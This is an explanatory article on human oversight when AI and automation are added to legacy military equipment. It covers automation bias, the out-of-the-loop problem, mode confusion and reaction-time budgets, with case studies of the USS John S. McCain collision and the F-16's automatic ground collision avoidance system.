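# Human oversight when AI is added to military equipment built for human operators

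## What it means to add AI to equipment built for human control

Armed forces are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to aircraft, ships, air defence systems and targeting procedures that they already use. Much of this equipment consists of legacy systems, whose controls, displays, software and procedures are designed for a trained person who sees what is happening, decides what to do and then does it. Adding new hardware or software to equipment already in service is called a retrofit. A retrofit with AI moves some of these tasks from the person to the software, which raises the question of whether the people responsible for the equipment can still understand and correct what it does.

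The pressure to retrofit is considerable. Steckler (2026) notes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that the Pentagon has directed the US Department of Defense to become an "AI-first" force. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), some companies have begun to develop software that would put fully autonomous AI into existing airframes. A commentary in the defence-policy outlet War on the Rocks accuses the department of trying to tack "AI-ready" components onto legacy systems "on the cheap".

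### What a crew does besides work the controls

Steering a ship or flying a helicopter is the part of the job that manuals describe and engineers can measure. The crew also look out of the window, notice a smell of hot wiring or a change in the engine's sound, repair what breaks, talk to other units and answer to a superior for the result. Much of this appears in no specification because there was always a crew on board who did it without being asked.

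Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, relays an example from Austin Gray of Blue Water Autonomy, which builds uncrewed ships. If a seagull flies into an engine intake on a crewed ship, someone cleans out the mess, inspects the ship and makes repairs, but on an uncrewed ship it is not obvious who would. Gray also told Steckler that uncrewed ships are still worse than people at spotting whales and pods of dolphins because of a lack of training data. Gray was talking about new ships, but a converted ship would also lose its crew, and its machinery would still be laid out for people to reach.

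The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general pattern in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote that designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to remove that person from the system, then leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. These leftover tasks form an arbitrary collection, for which the designers may have provided little support. Bainbridge was writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Later researchers called the underlying mistake the substitution myth. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) explains it as the belief that automation merely takes a person's place and leaves the rest of the job unchanged.

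### Obstacles in the old design

A retrofit can meet at least seven kinds of obstacle:

- A lever or valve that a hand has always moved may have no actuator, the device that turns an electronic command into movement.
- The onboard computers may be too old to run a modern AI model, and the data links too slow to feed it.
- Sensors meant for human eyes, such as a dial or a dim camera picture, may give software a poor signal or none.
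- A display sized for one task has no room for a second, so the operator has to switch between them and loses sight of one.
- Undocumented crew work drops out of the new design because no requirement mentions it.
- Stale data, such as an old map or an outdated list of sites, can pass through the software as if it were fresh.
- Approvals tied to the old software may lapse when the software changes, and testing then has to start again, at least in part.

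Steckler reports that the best object-detection models that fit on small onboard computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. That figure comes from drones with recent processors, and older computers are unlikely to do better. The manager of an Army AI programme said in 2024 that the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled, and an official on the Navy's surface-force AI task force said that the Navy captures only a tiny share of what its warships' sensors produce. Retesting can also reveal problems. The THAAD missile defence system, which the Army first fielded in 2008, failed tests after software upgrades as recently as 2020.

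### Oversight, and what the "loop" means

Oversight is the ability of a responsible person to know what a system is doing, judge it, and change or stop it in time. All of these are necessary. An operator with a stop button but a blank screen does not know what there is to stop. An officer who sees a list of targets without the reasons for selecting them has little basis for judging them. A pilot who understands a fault two seconds too late to act has no useful oversight of it.

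Military writers usually describe the arrangement by where the person stands in relation to a loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. What separates them is the default. If the operator is distracted, the first arrangement holds the action up and the second lets it go ahead. (US policy on weapons uses a different test, which turns on who selects the target; it belongs with the rules on approval and testing.)

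*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that phrases such as "human in the loop" suggest more human control than they guarantee. In robotics, which the paper gives as an early example, a signal does travel in a loop, from a sensor to a controller to an actuator and back, and a person can be part of that loop. A system that produces decisions often has no such return path, so "human in the loop" may mean only that somebody was present. Wilson and colleagues would rather ask who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether their intervention has any effect. These questions correspond fairly well to knowing, judging and intervening in time, and they are a better guide to a retrofit than its label.

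A survey of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared in decision tasks and in cases where the AI was already better than the person. The finding has limited bearing on military use, because an approving officer is there partly to answer for the decision and not only to improve its accuracy. Still, it is evidence against the assumption that a human check on good software always improves the outcome.

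*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes an approach to autonomous weapons that relies on direct supervision and the capacity to intervene, and points out that instant oversight is in tension with the purpose of an autonomous system. Autonomy saves little labour if someone must watch every action, but without anyone watching, nobody is in a position to intervene.

### Types and levels of automation

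An influential scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank divides automation into ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides and acts without any input from the person. The levels that matter most for oversight are in the middle, where the computer either suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves, or gives the person a limited time to veto an action before carrying it out.

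A single scale of automation doesn't show which tasks the computer performs. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, published in 2000 by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, therefore proposed that designers consider four functions separately, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A retrofit to an air defence console might gather and classify radar tracks with no human help, recommend which to engage, and leave the firing entirely to the operator. The F-16's collision avoidance system, by contrast, automates all four functions, but only for one narrow emergency.

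Experiments suggest that the choice of which function to automate matters when things go wrong. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), thirty people performed simulated control tasks at various levels of automation, which failed several times by design. While everything worked, people gained most when the automation carried out the actions, but they recovered worse from failures if it had been doing so. Performance was also worse when the person and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone.

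*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a simulator study with twelve professional pilots. The pilots always did the tracking and monitoring by hand, while the computer did none, some or all of the targeting. Tracking error was highest when the computer did none of it. The error also differed between partial automation, in which the pilot kept control of weapon release, and full automation, in which the computer found the target, identified it and released the weapon by itself. The sample was small, but the result suggests that how much of one task a computer takes over can affect how well a pilot performs another.

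### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss what the machine fails to report. For example, an analyst might confirm the wrong label on a building, or overlook an ambulance because the software drew no box around it.

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) classes this as misuse, meaning overreliance on automation, and links it to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews research that found both experts and novices become complacent, especially when the system is highly reliable. In one experiment, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

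The best-known demonstration, which Gouraud and colleagues recount, came from Parasuraman and others. Non-pilots worked on a flight simulation that combined tracking, fuel management and monitoring the engine instruments. They detected more than 70 percent of the engine faults when they did all three tasks by hand. When automation monitored the engines and they handled the other two tasks, their detection of its failures dropped substantially. The drop disappeared when supervising the automation was their only task. This raises a concern about retrofits, which are usually justified as freeing the crew for other work, because participants missed more failures when they had other work to do.

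Operators can also err by leaving useful automation switched off, which Parasuraman and Riley call disuse. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. A defence official told Steckler that during the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because the captain was unsure about using it in combat. Whether the delay was disuse or prudence depends on how good the update was.

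### The out-of-the-loop problem

Someone who monitors a task instead of doing it gradually loses awareness of its state and the skill to take it over. This is the out-of-the-loop problem, and Bainbridge's paper explains most of it. Manual skills decay without use, especially the fine sense of how much to move a control and when. An expert operator who has spent months watching may therefore have become inexperienced by the time something fails, when the process is behaving strangely and requires more skill than usual.

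Knowledge of the present situation decays faster. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from automation has had no such preparation and acts on minimal information. Motivation does not solve the problem, since laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge adds that making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

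If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person monitoring it cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules correctly. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls the monitor's task impossible when the computer was given the job because human judgement was inadequate.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, and then made it fail. After the failure, people with low awareness of the situation took longer to decide what to do. They thought the most likely cause of the low awareness was the shift from actively working with information to passively receiving it, and they found that the amount of control people kept affected how much awareness they lost. Better computers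 have not removed the problem. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) still describes people supervising machines that very rarely fail but need a few critical interventions when they do.

Automation can still be worthwhile despite these problems. Bainbridge herself reports a comparison in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets a stricter condition in its human-factors design standard, under which designers should automate a function only if doing so improves performance without reducing human involvement or awareness. Read literally, that would rule out many retrofits, including some that save lives.

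### Mode confusion

A mode is one of several states in which the same equipment responds differently to the same input. Mode confusion is an operator's mistaken belief about which state the system is in, or about who controls what. According to *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in the textbook *Behind Human Error*, the resulting errors require both a person who loses track of the mode and a system that interprets the person's input according to it. Sarter and Woods (1993) used the question "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" as the title of one part of their report to NASA on how airline pilots dealt with cockpit automation.

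Two airliner accidents in Gouraud and colleagues' review show how dangerous the confusion can be. Before the crash at Mont Sainte-Odile in France, the pilots selected the wrong units for the descent, and the aircraft descended far more steeply than they expected. The display showed the number without the unit, which was indicated on the selection button. In the other accident, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 was preoccupied with a warning light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending.

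Retrofits make this sort of error more likely. Each function the software can take over adds at least one state in which the crew does not control it, and the old controls may look exactly the same whether the crew or the software is in charge.

### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the first sign that something is wrong and the moment it can no longer be corrected. Oversight works only if

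time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time left before the outcome is fixed.

In an invented example, a transport aircraft is flying 300 metres above the ground when a fault in its trim, the setting that holds the nose at a steady angle, begins to push the nose down. Under manual control, the aircraft sinks at 10 metres per second and needs 100 metres of height to level off. That leaves the pilot 200 metres, or 20 seconds, to respond. The pilot feels the control column pull and reacts quickly.

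Now suppose the air force has added an autopilot. For a minute it holds the nose up against the growing fault, without any message to the crew. Then it reaches the limit of the force it can apply and disconnects. The fault has grown, so the aircraft sinks at 15 metres per second and needs 120 metres to level off. The crew has 180 metres, or 12 seconds. The pilot, who was busy with something else, has to work out what the autopilot had been doing and then handle an aircraft badly out of trim.

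| | Manual flight | With the autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 2 s | 3 s |
| Understand | 4 s | 6 s |
| Decide | 2 s | 2 s |
| Act | 3 s | 4 s |
| Total needed | 11 s | 15 s |
| Time left | 20 s | 12 s |
| Margin | 9 s | −3 s |

The automation has increased the time the pilot needs (the left side of the condition) and reduced the time available (the right side). The crew could have survived either change alone, because an alert pilot who needs 11 seconds can still respond within 12, and a slow one who needs 15 can respond within 20. A test programme that examined the two changes separately could therefore pass both. Even if a louder alarm cut the time to notice from three seconds to one, the slow pilot would still need 13 seconds, which is more than the 12 available.

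An earlier first sign of failure would help. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the failure is beyond control, and recommended that automation also monitor whatever it controls for unusual movements and fail obviously. In the example, a message at the start of the minute would have given the crew 72 seconds instead of 12.

How much a person can help therefore depends on how fast the failure develops. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown was workable when the process can wait several minutes. When there is less time, operators may save some by using responses they have practised until they no longer need to think about them, which takes frequent training on a realistic simulator. Only a reliable automatic response can handle failures that develop within seconds and without warning. If engineers cannot supply one and the consequences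 of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the system.

Combat increases the time an overseer needs to understand what is happening and reduces the time left to act. *Stop Saying "AI"* argues that the mental load on a commander grows as that person directs more and more capable aircraft, while the faster tempo of AI-enabled fighting encourages others to see the human as a bottleneck. These pressures make it tempting to remove the person. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) proposes that overseers work habitually with the particular system they oversee, much as a handler works with an animal. Such familiarity might well reduce the time they need to understand, but it would not give them more time to act.

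### Learned and conventional software

Machine learning produces software that derives its behaviour from training data rather than from rules written by programmers, as in conventional software. It was used to create the AI agents for the X-62A test aircraft and the VENOM F-16s, and the image recognition in the Maven Smart System, which assists with targeting. The Black Hawk helicopter converted to fly without a crew and the drones that crews command from Apache and fighter cockpits use conventional software for much of their control, along with a varying share of learned software.

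The touch-screen steering of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance and the Patriot air defence system run on conventional software, so they are not AI in the present sense. They are still relevant because their effects on operators are the best documented, and because skill decay, misplaced trust and confusion about modes result from the change in the operator's job, however the software was made. Learned software may well be harder to understand. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* refers to systems that are opaque and potentially unpredictable. An investigator can in principle trace a conventional program line by line, but an operator with a few seconds to act cannot do that with either kind of software.

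## The touch-screen steering of the destroyer USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* near Singapore when its crew mistakenly concluded that the steering had failed. While they tried to regain control, the destroyer turned left into the tanker's path, and the collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. The damage to the destroyer came to over $100 million, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*.

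The ship's control system ran on conventional software, not AI, and investigators found no malfunction. But a retrofit the year before the collision had put the throttles on touch screens, and control of the ship could now pass from one sailor to another without either noticing.

### A bridge for fewer sailors

In the early 2000s the Navy wanted to modernise its ageing destroyers and run its ships with fewer people. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who reconstructed the accident for the news organisation ProPublica in 2019, describe the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System (IBNS) as one of the more modest results. A dozen or more sailors could crowd a traditional bridge, but as few as three could navigate a ship with IBNS. The Navy awarded the first contract to Northrop Grumman in 2008, and the first destroyer sailed with the system in 2011.

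To install the system, contractors had to string more than three miles of cable through each ship, and the Navy could convert only three or four ships a year. Northrop Grumman kept improving the system in the meantime, so the controls on one destroyer might not match those on the next. In 2014 Navy officials discovered that one component malfunctioned if it tracked more than 150 vessels, and they told crews to delete some before the total got that high. A former Navy technician told the reporters that technicians would disable the touch screen so that a stray tap could not move the rudder. Sailors then steered with the wheel, which the retrofit had left in place.

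In 2016, the *McCain* became the first ship in the Japan-based Seventh Fleet to receive the system. In August 2017, the system issued 63 alerts, mostly about the steering. The crew cleared most of them quickly, often by rebooting. Because it was short of staff, the Navy had waived the requirement for a specially trained technician on board.

### The backup mode and the missing safeguard

The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, stopped trusting the automated functions. He told investigators that he and two other captains had agreed the functions were too complex for crowded waters. He preferred backup manual mode, which gave him more direct control. According to Soule's summary of the NTSB's analysis, this was the ship's typical configuration. Sanchez ordered it at 04:36 on the morning of the collision, after another false alarm.

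In the normal, computer-assisted mode, steering moves to another station only after the sailors at both stations press a button to acknowledge the change. In backup manual mode, the software continuously offers control to every other steering station, and any of them can take it unilaterally. This makes military sense because, if an attack destroys the bridge, sailors elsewhere must be able to steer without waiting for anyone there to agree. In a busy strait, however, it removed the one step that would have alerted the helmsman, the sailor at the wheel, that he was about to lose the steering.

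Parasuraman and Riley would call Sanchez's choice disuse of automation, and the false alarms gave him grounds for it. Manual mode felt most like the old controls, but it was still part of the new software, and he did not know that it had fewer protections than the mode he distrusted. The instruction manual on board was three years out of date.

### The last minutes

At about 05:19 Sanchez saw that the helmsman was struggling to hold the course and adjust the speed at the same time. The helmsman had been in the Navy for six months and had steered the ship alone only six times before. Sanchez ordered him to keep the wheel and a second sailor to take the throttles at the next station, called the lee helm. Nobody had discussed splitting the work beforehand, and the helmsman could recall doing it only once or twice.

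According to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, released in 2017, steering moved to the lee helm at 05:20:39. No supervisor had ordered the transfer, and nobody noticed it. The helmsman had been holding one to four degrees of right rudder to counter the current. The transfer centred the rudder, and the ship began to swing left.

It remains unknown who caused the transfer. The NTSB thought someone had probably initiated it at the lee helm, but the three sailors at the console all denied touching anything that could have caused it.

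Control of the throttles was meant to move to the lee helm, in two steps because the ship has two propeller shafts. The sailors' immediate supervisor transferred the left shaft at 05:20:47. Before he could transfer the right one, the helmsman turned the wheel, got no response and reported a loss of steering. The supervisor stopped the transfer to announce the emergency over the intercom, when the tanker was about 530 metres away.

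For the next two minutes the officers treated the problem as a machinery fault, a natural assumption after a month of steering alerts. Within about 15 seconds they switched both rudders to the reserve steering units, which could not help because the original units were working. They also sent sailors to aft steering, an auxiliary station at the stern. The ship had no complete list of who should go there, and the first sailor arrived at 05:21:55.

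The second error then made the turn much worse. Normally the software links the two throttles, so sliding one on the screen moves both. The transfer had separated them. When Sanchez ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots, just after 05:22, the lee helmsman reduced only the left shaft, from 87 to 44 revolutions per minute. He later remembered ticking the box that links the shafts, but the Navy and the NTSB found that the shafts had kept running separately. With the right propeller driving harder, the ship's rate of turn doubled, from about a quarter of a degree per second to more than half a degree.

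Sanchez remembered staring at an indicator that showed the rudders at zero while the ship veered left. At 05:22:45 his second-in-command noticed that the ship was not slowing as expected, so Sanchez ordered 5 knots. The lee helmsman did not match the throttles until 05:23:24, more than a minute after they diverged.

The bridge and the aft steering station at the stern each had a large red button that transferred control to the station where it was pressed. Many of the crew believed that the button sent control to the stern. So after aft steering took over at 05:23:01, a sailor on the bridge, apparently trying to help, pressed the button there and took control back. Aft steering regained it at 05:23:27. In the confusion, the aft helmsman also took over without checking the rudder setting on his console, which was 33 degrees left.

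At 05:23:44 the crew had nearly stopped the turn, but the ship was pointing 53 degrees to the left of its intended course. The tanker struck the ship 14 seconds later.

The collision came 3 minutes and 19 seconds after the transfer of steering. The Washington Examiner's *’30 seconds’: Deadly USS McCain collision could have been avoided* reports the NTSB's conclusion that the crew could still have avoided the tanker about 30 seconds before it hit. The crew therefore had about 2 minutes and 50 seconds to act, which is a long time by cockpit standards. According to the NTSB, pressing the red button on the bridge when the steering first seemed lost would have restored control and probably prevented the collision. The crew spent the time trying to find out what was wrong, but nobody on the bridge succeeded.

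### What the levers had shown

When two mechanical throttles stand side by side, a sailor who pushes only one forward feels it in the hand, and an officer nearby can see, without asking or being told, that the levers no longer line up. The NTSB's report, quoted by the trade site Naval Technology, similarly notes that mechanical throttles convey direction and force, and that an operator can confirm by sight or touch that they are working together.

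The touch screens displayed the same facts, but someone had to look for them. The name of the station in control appeared in a small box, in green text slightly larger than ordinary print. ProPublica later built a 3D replica of the console, which shows how easy it was to miss which station had the steering or whether the shafts were linked. The NTSB found that the bridge team had not been monitoring how the lee helmsman carried out his orders. A supervisor could have checked levers at a glance, but to check the screen he had to read it over the lee helmsman's shoulder, in the dark, during an emergency.

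The wheel may have misled the crew more than the screens did. It looked and turned as it always had, but the crew could now transfer steering between stations, so the sailor holding the wheel was not necessarily steering the ship. This kind of mistake is called mode confusion, and the wheel's familiarity helped sustain it.

### Training, fatigue and design

The Navy's collision report blamed loss of awareness after mistakes with the steering and propulsion controls, failure to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, and crew members' poor knowledge of the system. The US Navy's *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2017) was harsher, attributing the accident primarily to complacency, over-confidence and failure to follow procedures. It also acknowledges that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, was properly trained to operate the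 console during a steering emergency. Complacency is therefore a weak explanation for what happened at the console, though it may help explain the captain's planning.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed backup manual mode as a contributing factor. The NTSB did not mention the touch screens in its probable cause statement, but it did in its 27 findings, which the boating magazine PassageMaker reprints. One finding is that the system's design made the operators' errors more likely.

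There is plenty of evidence that the training was inadequate. The chief petty officer responsible for teaching the crew had received at most an hour of instruction. He had cleared the sailors on loan from a cruiser without IBNS, including the lee helmsman and his supervisor, for duty without proper training. Soule adds that the qualification standard did not require sailors to demonstrate a transfer of control between stations. Better teaching would have had to go beyond the Navy's manual, which ProPublica found never mentioned the button for linking the shafts.

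Fatigue also contributed to the collision. The NTSB judged the bridge crew, and the lee helmsman in particular, to be acutely fatigued. Against his senior officers' advice, Sanchez had delayed calling up the larger, more experienced team that normally takes a ship into port, so that its members could sleep an extra hour. The Navy believes a collision would have been unlikely if he had called them in good time.

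Investigators disagreed about the tanker's part in the collision. According to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*, Singapore's transport ministry held that insufficient action by the tanker's crew had contributed. The NTSB concluded that the tanker's master could not reasonably have recognised the danger in time to manoeuvre clear.

It seems that the design made the errors easy to commit and hard to see, and that poor training and fatigue left nobody able to find them in time. The best argument against blaming the design is that destroyers had sailed with IBNS for six years without a major accident, and a rested and well-trained helmsman would probably have read the green text. But the people at the helm are often the least experienced on board, so a control that is safe only when experts use it is a poor choice for them. The Navy's wider review of its 2017 accidents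 also criticised designers for adding automation to save money without considering its effect on people trained on the older equipment.

Sanchez and the chief petty officer pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, and the Navy removed five senior commanders above Sanchez, four of them admirals. But Miller and colleagues found no known consequences for anyone responsible for developing or deploying the system.

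### How far the case applies to AI

The collision shows that people can lose track of who has control during a transfer. Two sailors stood side by side and could talk to each other, yet for more than two minutes neither realised which of them had the steering. If one of the parties is software, as when a pilot and an AI agent exchange control of an aircraft by a switch, the person cannot ask a colleague who has control, so the display has to make it obvious.

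The case is less useful for other questions. IBNS did not decide where the ship should go, so the accident is not evidence of how people supervise software whose choices they cannot predict. It is also not an example of skills fading through long monitoring, because the helmsman was steering by hand and had never had much practice. A single collision cannot show how much this kind of retrofit raises the risk of an accident.

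### The return to physical throttles

The Navy kept IBNS but warned every destroyer's crew that control could move inadvertently. It told captains to split steering and speed between two sailors, as Sanchez had done, whenever they used the system. The NTSB recommended keeping destroyers with IBNS in computer-assisted modes except in emergencies.

In 2019 the Navy also decided to bring back physical throttles. Professional Mariner's *Navy reverting to physical throttles on destroyers after McCain collision* quotes Rear Admiral William Galinis, who then ran the Navy's ship programmes, as saying the fleet's request was "just give us the throttles that we can use". He said the replacement was almost a kit and relatively easy to install. The Navy planned the first installation for the summer of 2020. It told ProPublica that over seven years it would refit 32 existing destroyers with throttles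 and simpler screens, and fit both to new ships.

Progress since then is hard to measure because the Navy does not appear to have published a count of the ships it has finished. Sailors from USS *Fitzgerald* practised on the new controls in May 2023, a year before the Navy expected to install them (Sullivan, *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*, 2023). According to TechSpot's *The US Navy is replacing touchscreen controls with mechanical versions*, USS *Ted Stevens* was due to be the first destroyer built with physical throttles. HII delivered it in December 2025 (ASDNews, *HII Delivers Destroyer Ted Stevens (DDG 128) to US Navy*, 2025). The seven years run out at the end of 2026.

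Meanwhile, the Navy has begun installing another control system on destroyers. *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors* (Ell, 2025) describes it as government-owned steering and propulsion software, originally developed for aircraft carriers and adopted partly to reduce the variation between ships. In May 2025, Navy engineers were still supporting this software alongside both IBNS and an older bridge system. A sailor who changes ships may still find unfamiliar controls, as the *McCain*'s lee helmsman did.

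## Automatic ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from the pilot for a few seconds when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It rolls the jet upright, pulls it out of its dive and returns control to the pilot. This transfer is deliberate, unlike the one on the *McCain*, where control passed from one sailor to another without either of them noticing. Like the destroyer's steering system, Auto GCAS runs on conventional software, not machine learning. The US Air Force began installing it in 2014 on fighters already in service.

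### Why warnings were not enough

Air forces call it controlled flight into terrain when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) gives estimates that such crashes account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of all F-16 deaths.

Some pilots who fly into the ground are unconscious. In a hard turn or pull-up, a force several times normal gravity (several g) drains blood from the brain. In April 2018, a pilot in the Thunderbirds, the US Air Force's display team, went quickly from about −2 g to more than 8 g and was incapacitated for five seconds, according to Air Force Times' *Thunderbirds pilot killed in crash lost consciousness in high-G maneuver* (2018). He began trying to recover the jet about a second before it hit the ground.

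Other pilots are awake but wrong about which way is up. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spatial Disorientation Led to Fatal F-16 Crash* describes how Matthew LaCourse lost sight of the aircraft he was following over the Gulf of Mexico in November 2014. His manoeuvres had disturbed the fluid in his inner ear, which people rely on to sense movement.

The Air Force had tried six warning systems on the F-16 before Auto GCAS. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) explain in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* that a warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react and manoeuvre, so it often sounds when an alert pilot sees no danger. Pilots learned to ignore the warnings, and busy or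 disoriented pilots missed some altogether. Extra training did not help, and neither total nor recent flying experience predicted who would crash.

A warning mainly shortens the time a pilot takes to notice the danger. A disoriented pilot still has to work out where the horizon is, and an unconscious one cannot respond at all.

Engineers were flying an automatic recovery system on a test F-16 in the mid-1980s. It used a radar altimeter, which measured the jet's height above the ground directly below and could not detect a hillside ahead. A digital terrain map replaced the altimeter in 1992, and a joint US-Swedish programme demonstrated the updated system on an ordinary F-16 in 1998. Pilots then waited another 16 years for it. Griffin and colleagues attribute the delay to cost, because the system required new hardware until general upgrades between 2000 and 2005 made a software-only version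 possible on newer jets. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2017), a set of slides that the US Air Force cleared for release, instead presents the delay as a case of people dying because others distrusted automation. Both explanations may be right, since distrust makes funding harder to get. In 2001, a test pilot and a photographer died in an F-16 that an automatic recovery could have saved, a squadron commander said in an account from Air Force Reserve Command.

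### How the system decides to act

Auto GCAS repeats the first four of these steps throughout the flight and goes on to the last two only in an emergency:

1. It finds the aircraft's position from GPS and inertial sensors, and places it on a digital terrain map that the pilot loads before take-off.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment, given its present speed and attitude. The recovery is always a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up.
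3. It scans the map ahead in a fan shape, which bends into the turn if the aircraft is turning and becomes an octagon in a steep dive. It divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which reduces the terrain to a simple two-dimensional profile.
4. It lays the predicted path over the profile. If any part of the path touches the ground, it requests a recovery, which engineers call a fly-up.
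5. The flight control computer rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
6. The system returns control to the pilot.

The comparison in step 4 uses the recovery path, not the aircraft's current path. A pilot diving at a target may be heading straight for the ground, but the system does not intervene as long as a recovery would still clear it.

A fixed trigger height would not work nearly as well. If the aircraft's speed V stays constant and the time for the roll is ignored, a pull-up at n g from a dive at angle γ costs a height of

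h = (V² / g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared and ln is the natural logarithm. At 250 metres per second and 5 g, a 10-degree dive costs about 24 metres and a 60-degree dive about 750 metres. A trigger set at 750 metres would interrupt almost all low flying, and one set at 24 metres would come far too late for the steeper dive. The F-22 programme nevertheless chose a simple preset altitude, while keeping the automatic recovery itself.

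### The last second and a half

The designers needed to know how late an automatic recovery had to start for pilots not to regard it as an interruption. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes the flight tests that determined this. Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to.

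In Burns's summary, pilots do not want to come within about 1.5 seconds of hitting the ground. Her team therefore set Auto GCAS to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of available reaction time remained. This seems to mean how much longer the computer could wait and still recover the jet, not the time before impact. The website Fighter Sweep describes one case in which the system began its recovery at 8,760 feet (about 2,700 metres) and 652 knots, when the jet was still seconds from impact.

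A pilot who first learns of the danger with 0.8 seconds left cannot notice, understand, decide and act in time. The Thunderbirds pilot would have needed more than five seconds. The computer has already completed the first three steps when it reaches the trigger, and its prediction includes the time the aircraft takes to roll and pull up. Therefore, only the computer meets the time-budget condition.

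The system's delay before acting matters just as much. If Burns's two figures are measured from the same moment, an alert pilot will normally have pulled up at least 0.7 seconds before the computer would act. A pilot who has not pulled up by the time the computer acts is very probably unaware of the danger or unable to respond, so the delay partly makes up for the system's lack of a sensor for consciousness.

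The pilot cannot realistically assess a fly-up and veto it in that time. The arrangement is nominally human-on-the-loop, but most of the judgement has to come earlier, when engineers test the recovery and when pilots decide whether to leave the system on.

### A safety system that puts safety from crashes third

Griffin and colleagues list three requirements for the system in order of precedence. First, it must do no harm by causing an accident. Second, it must not interfere with the pilot's mission, which Lyons and colleagues phrase as "do not impede". Third, it must prevent collisions with the ground. If preventing a collision might harm the aircraft or stop the pilot from doing the job, the system becomes inactive.

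Preventing crashes does not come first in this order, although it is the system's whole purpose, because pilots had ignored or switched off earlier warning equipment that annoyed them. A system cannot prevent crashes when it is off. The ranking also leaves some crashes that Auto GCAS does not prevent. For instance, it goes into standby when the landing gear is down. Several F-16 operators asked for protection during landing as well, but a study found that automatic recoveries there would probably produce too many false alarms.

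Before allowing a recovery, monitoring software also checks that the parts without a backup are working, because an error in the navigation data could make the pull-up itself dangerous. The system can avoid only the ground that its map contains. Auto GCAS also does not look for other aircraft, so a pull-up could in principle lead into one. AFRL developed a separate system to prevent mid-air collisions and then worked on combining the two.

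As a fly-up approaches, two chevrons move towards each other on the head-up display, the glass screen in front of the pilot, and an audible warning sounds. The pilot can still override the system or turn it off. A conscious pilot can also pull harder than the automatic 5 g. The first pilot the system saved, during a steep strafing attack in November 2014, pulled 7 g and recovered roughly 1,300 feet (400 metres) higher than the system would have alone.

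The software can sometimes cancel the pilot's stick and pedal inputs. Griffin and colleagues do not give a reason, but a good one would be that an unconscious pilot might slump against the stick.

### Jets with no software to change

The F-16's stick sends electrical signals to a flight control computer, which moves the control surfaces through actuators. There is no mechanical link between the stick and the surfaces. Retrofits often lack such actuators, but the F-16 already had them. The computer is digital in production versions from Block 40 onwards, so the Air Force could add Auto GCAS to them as a software update.

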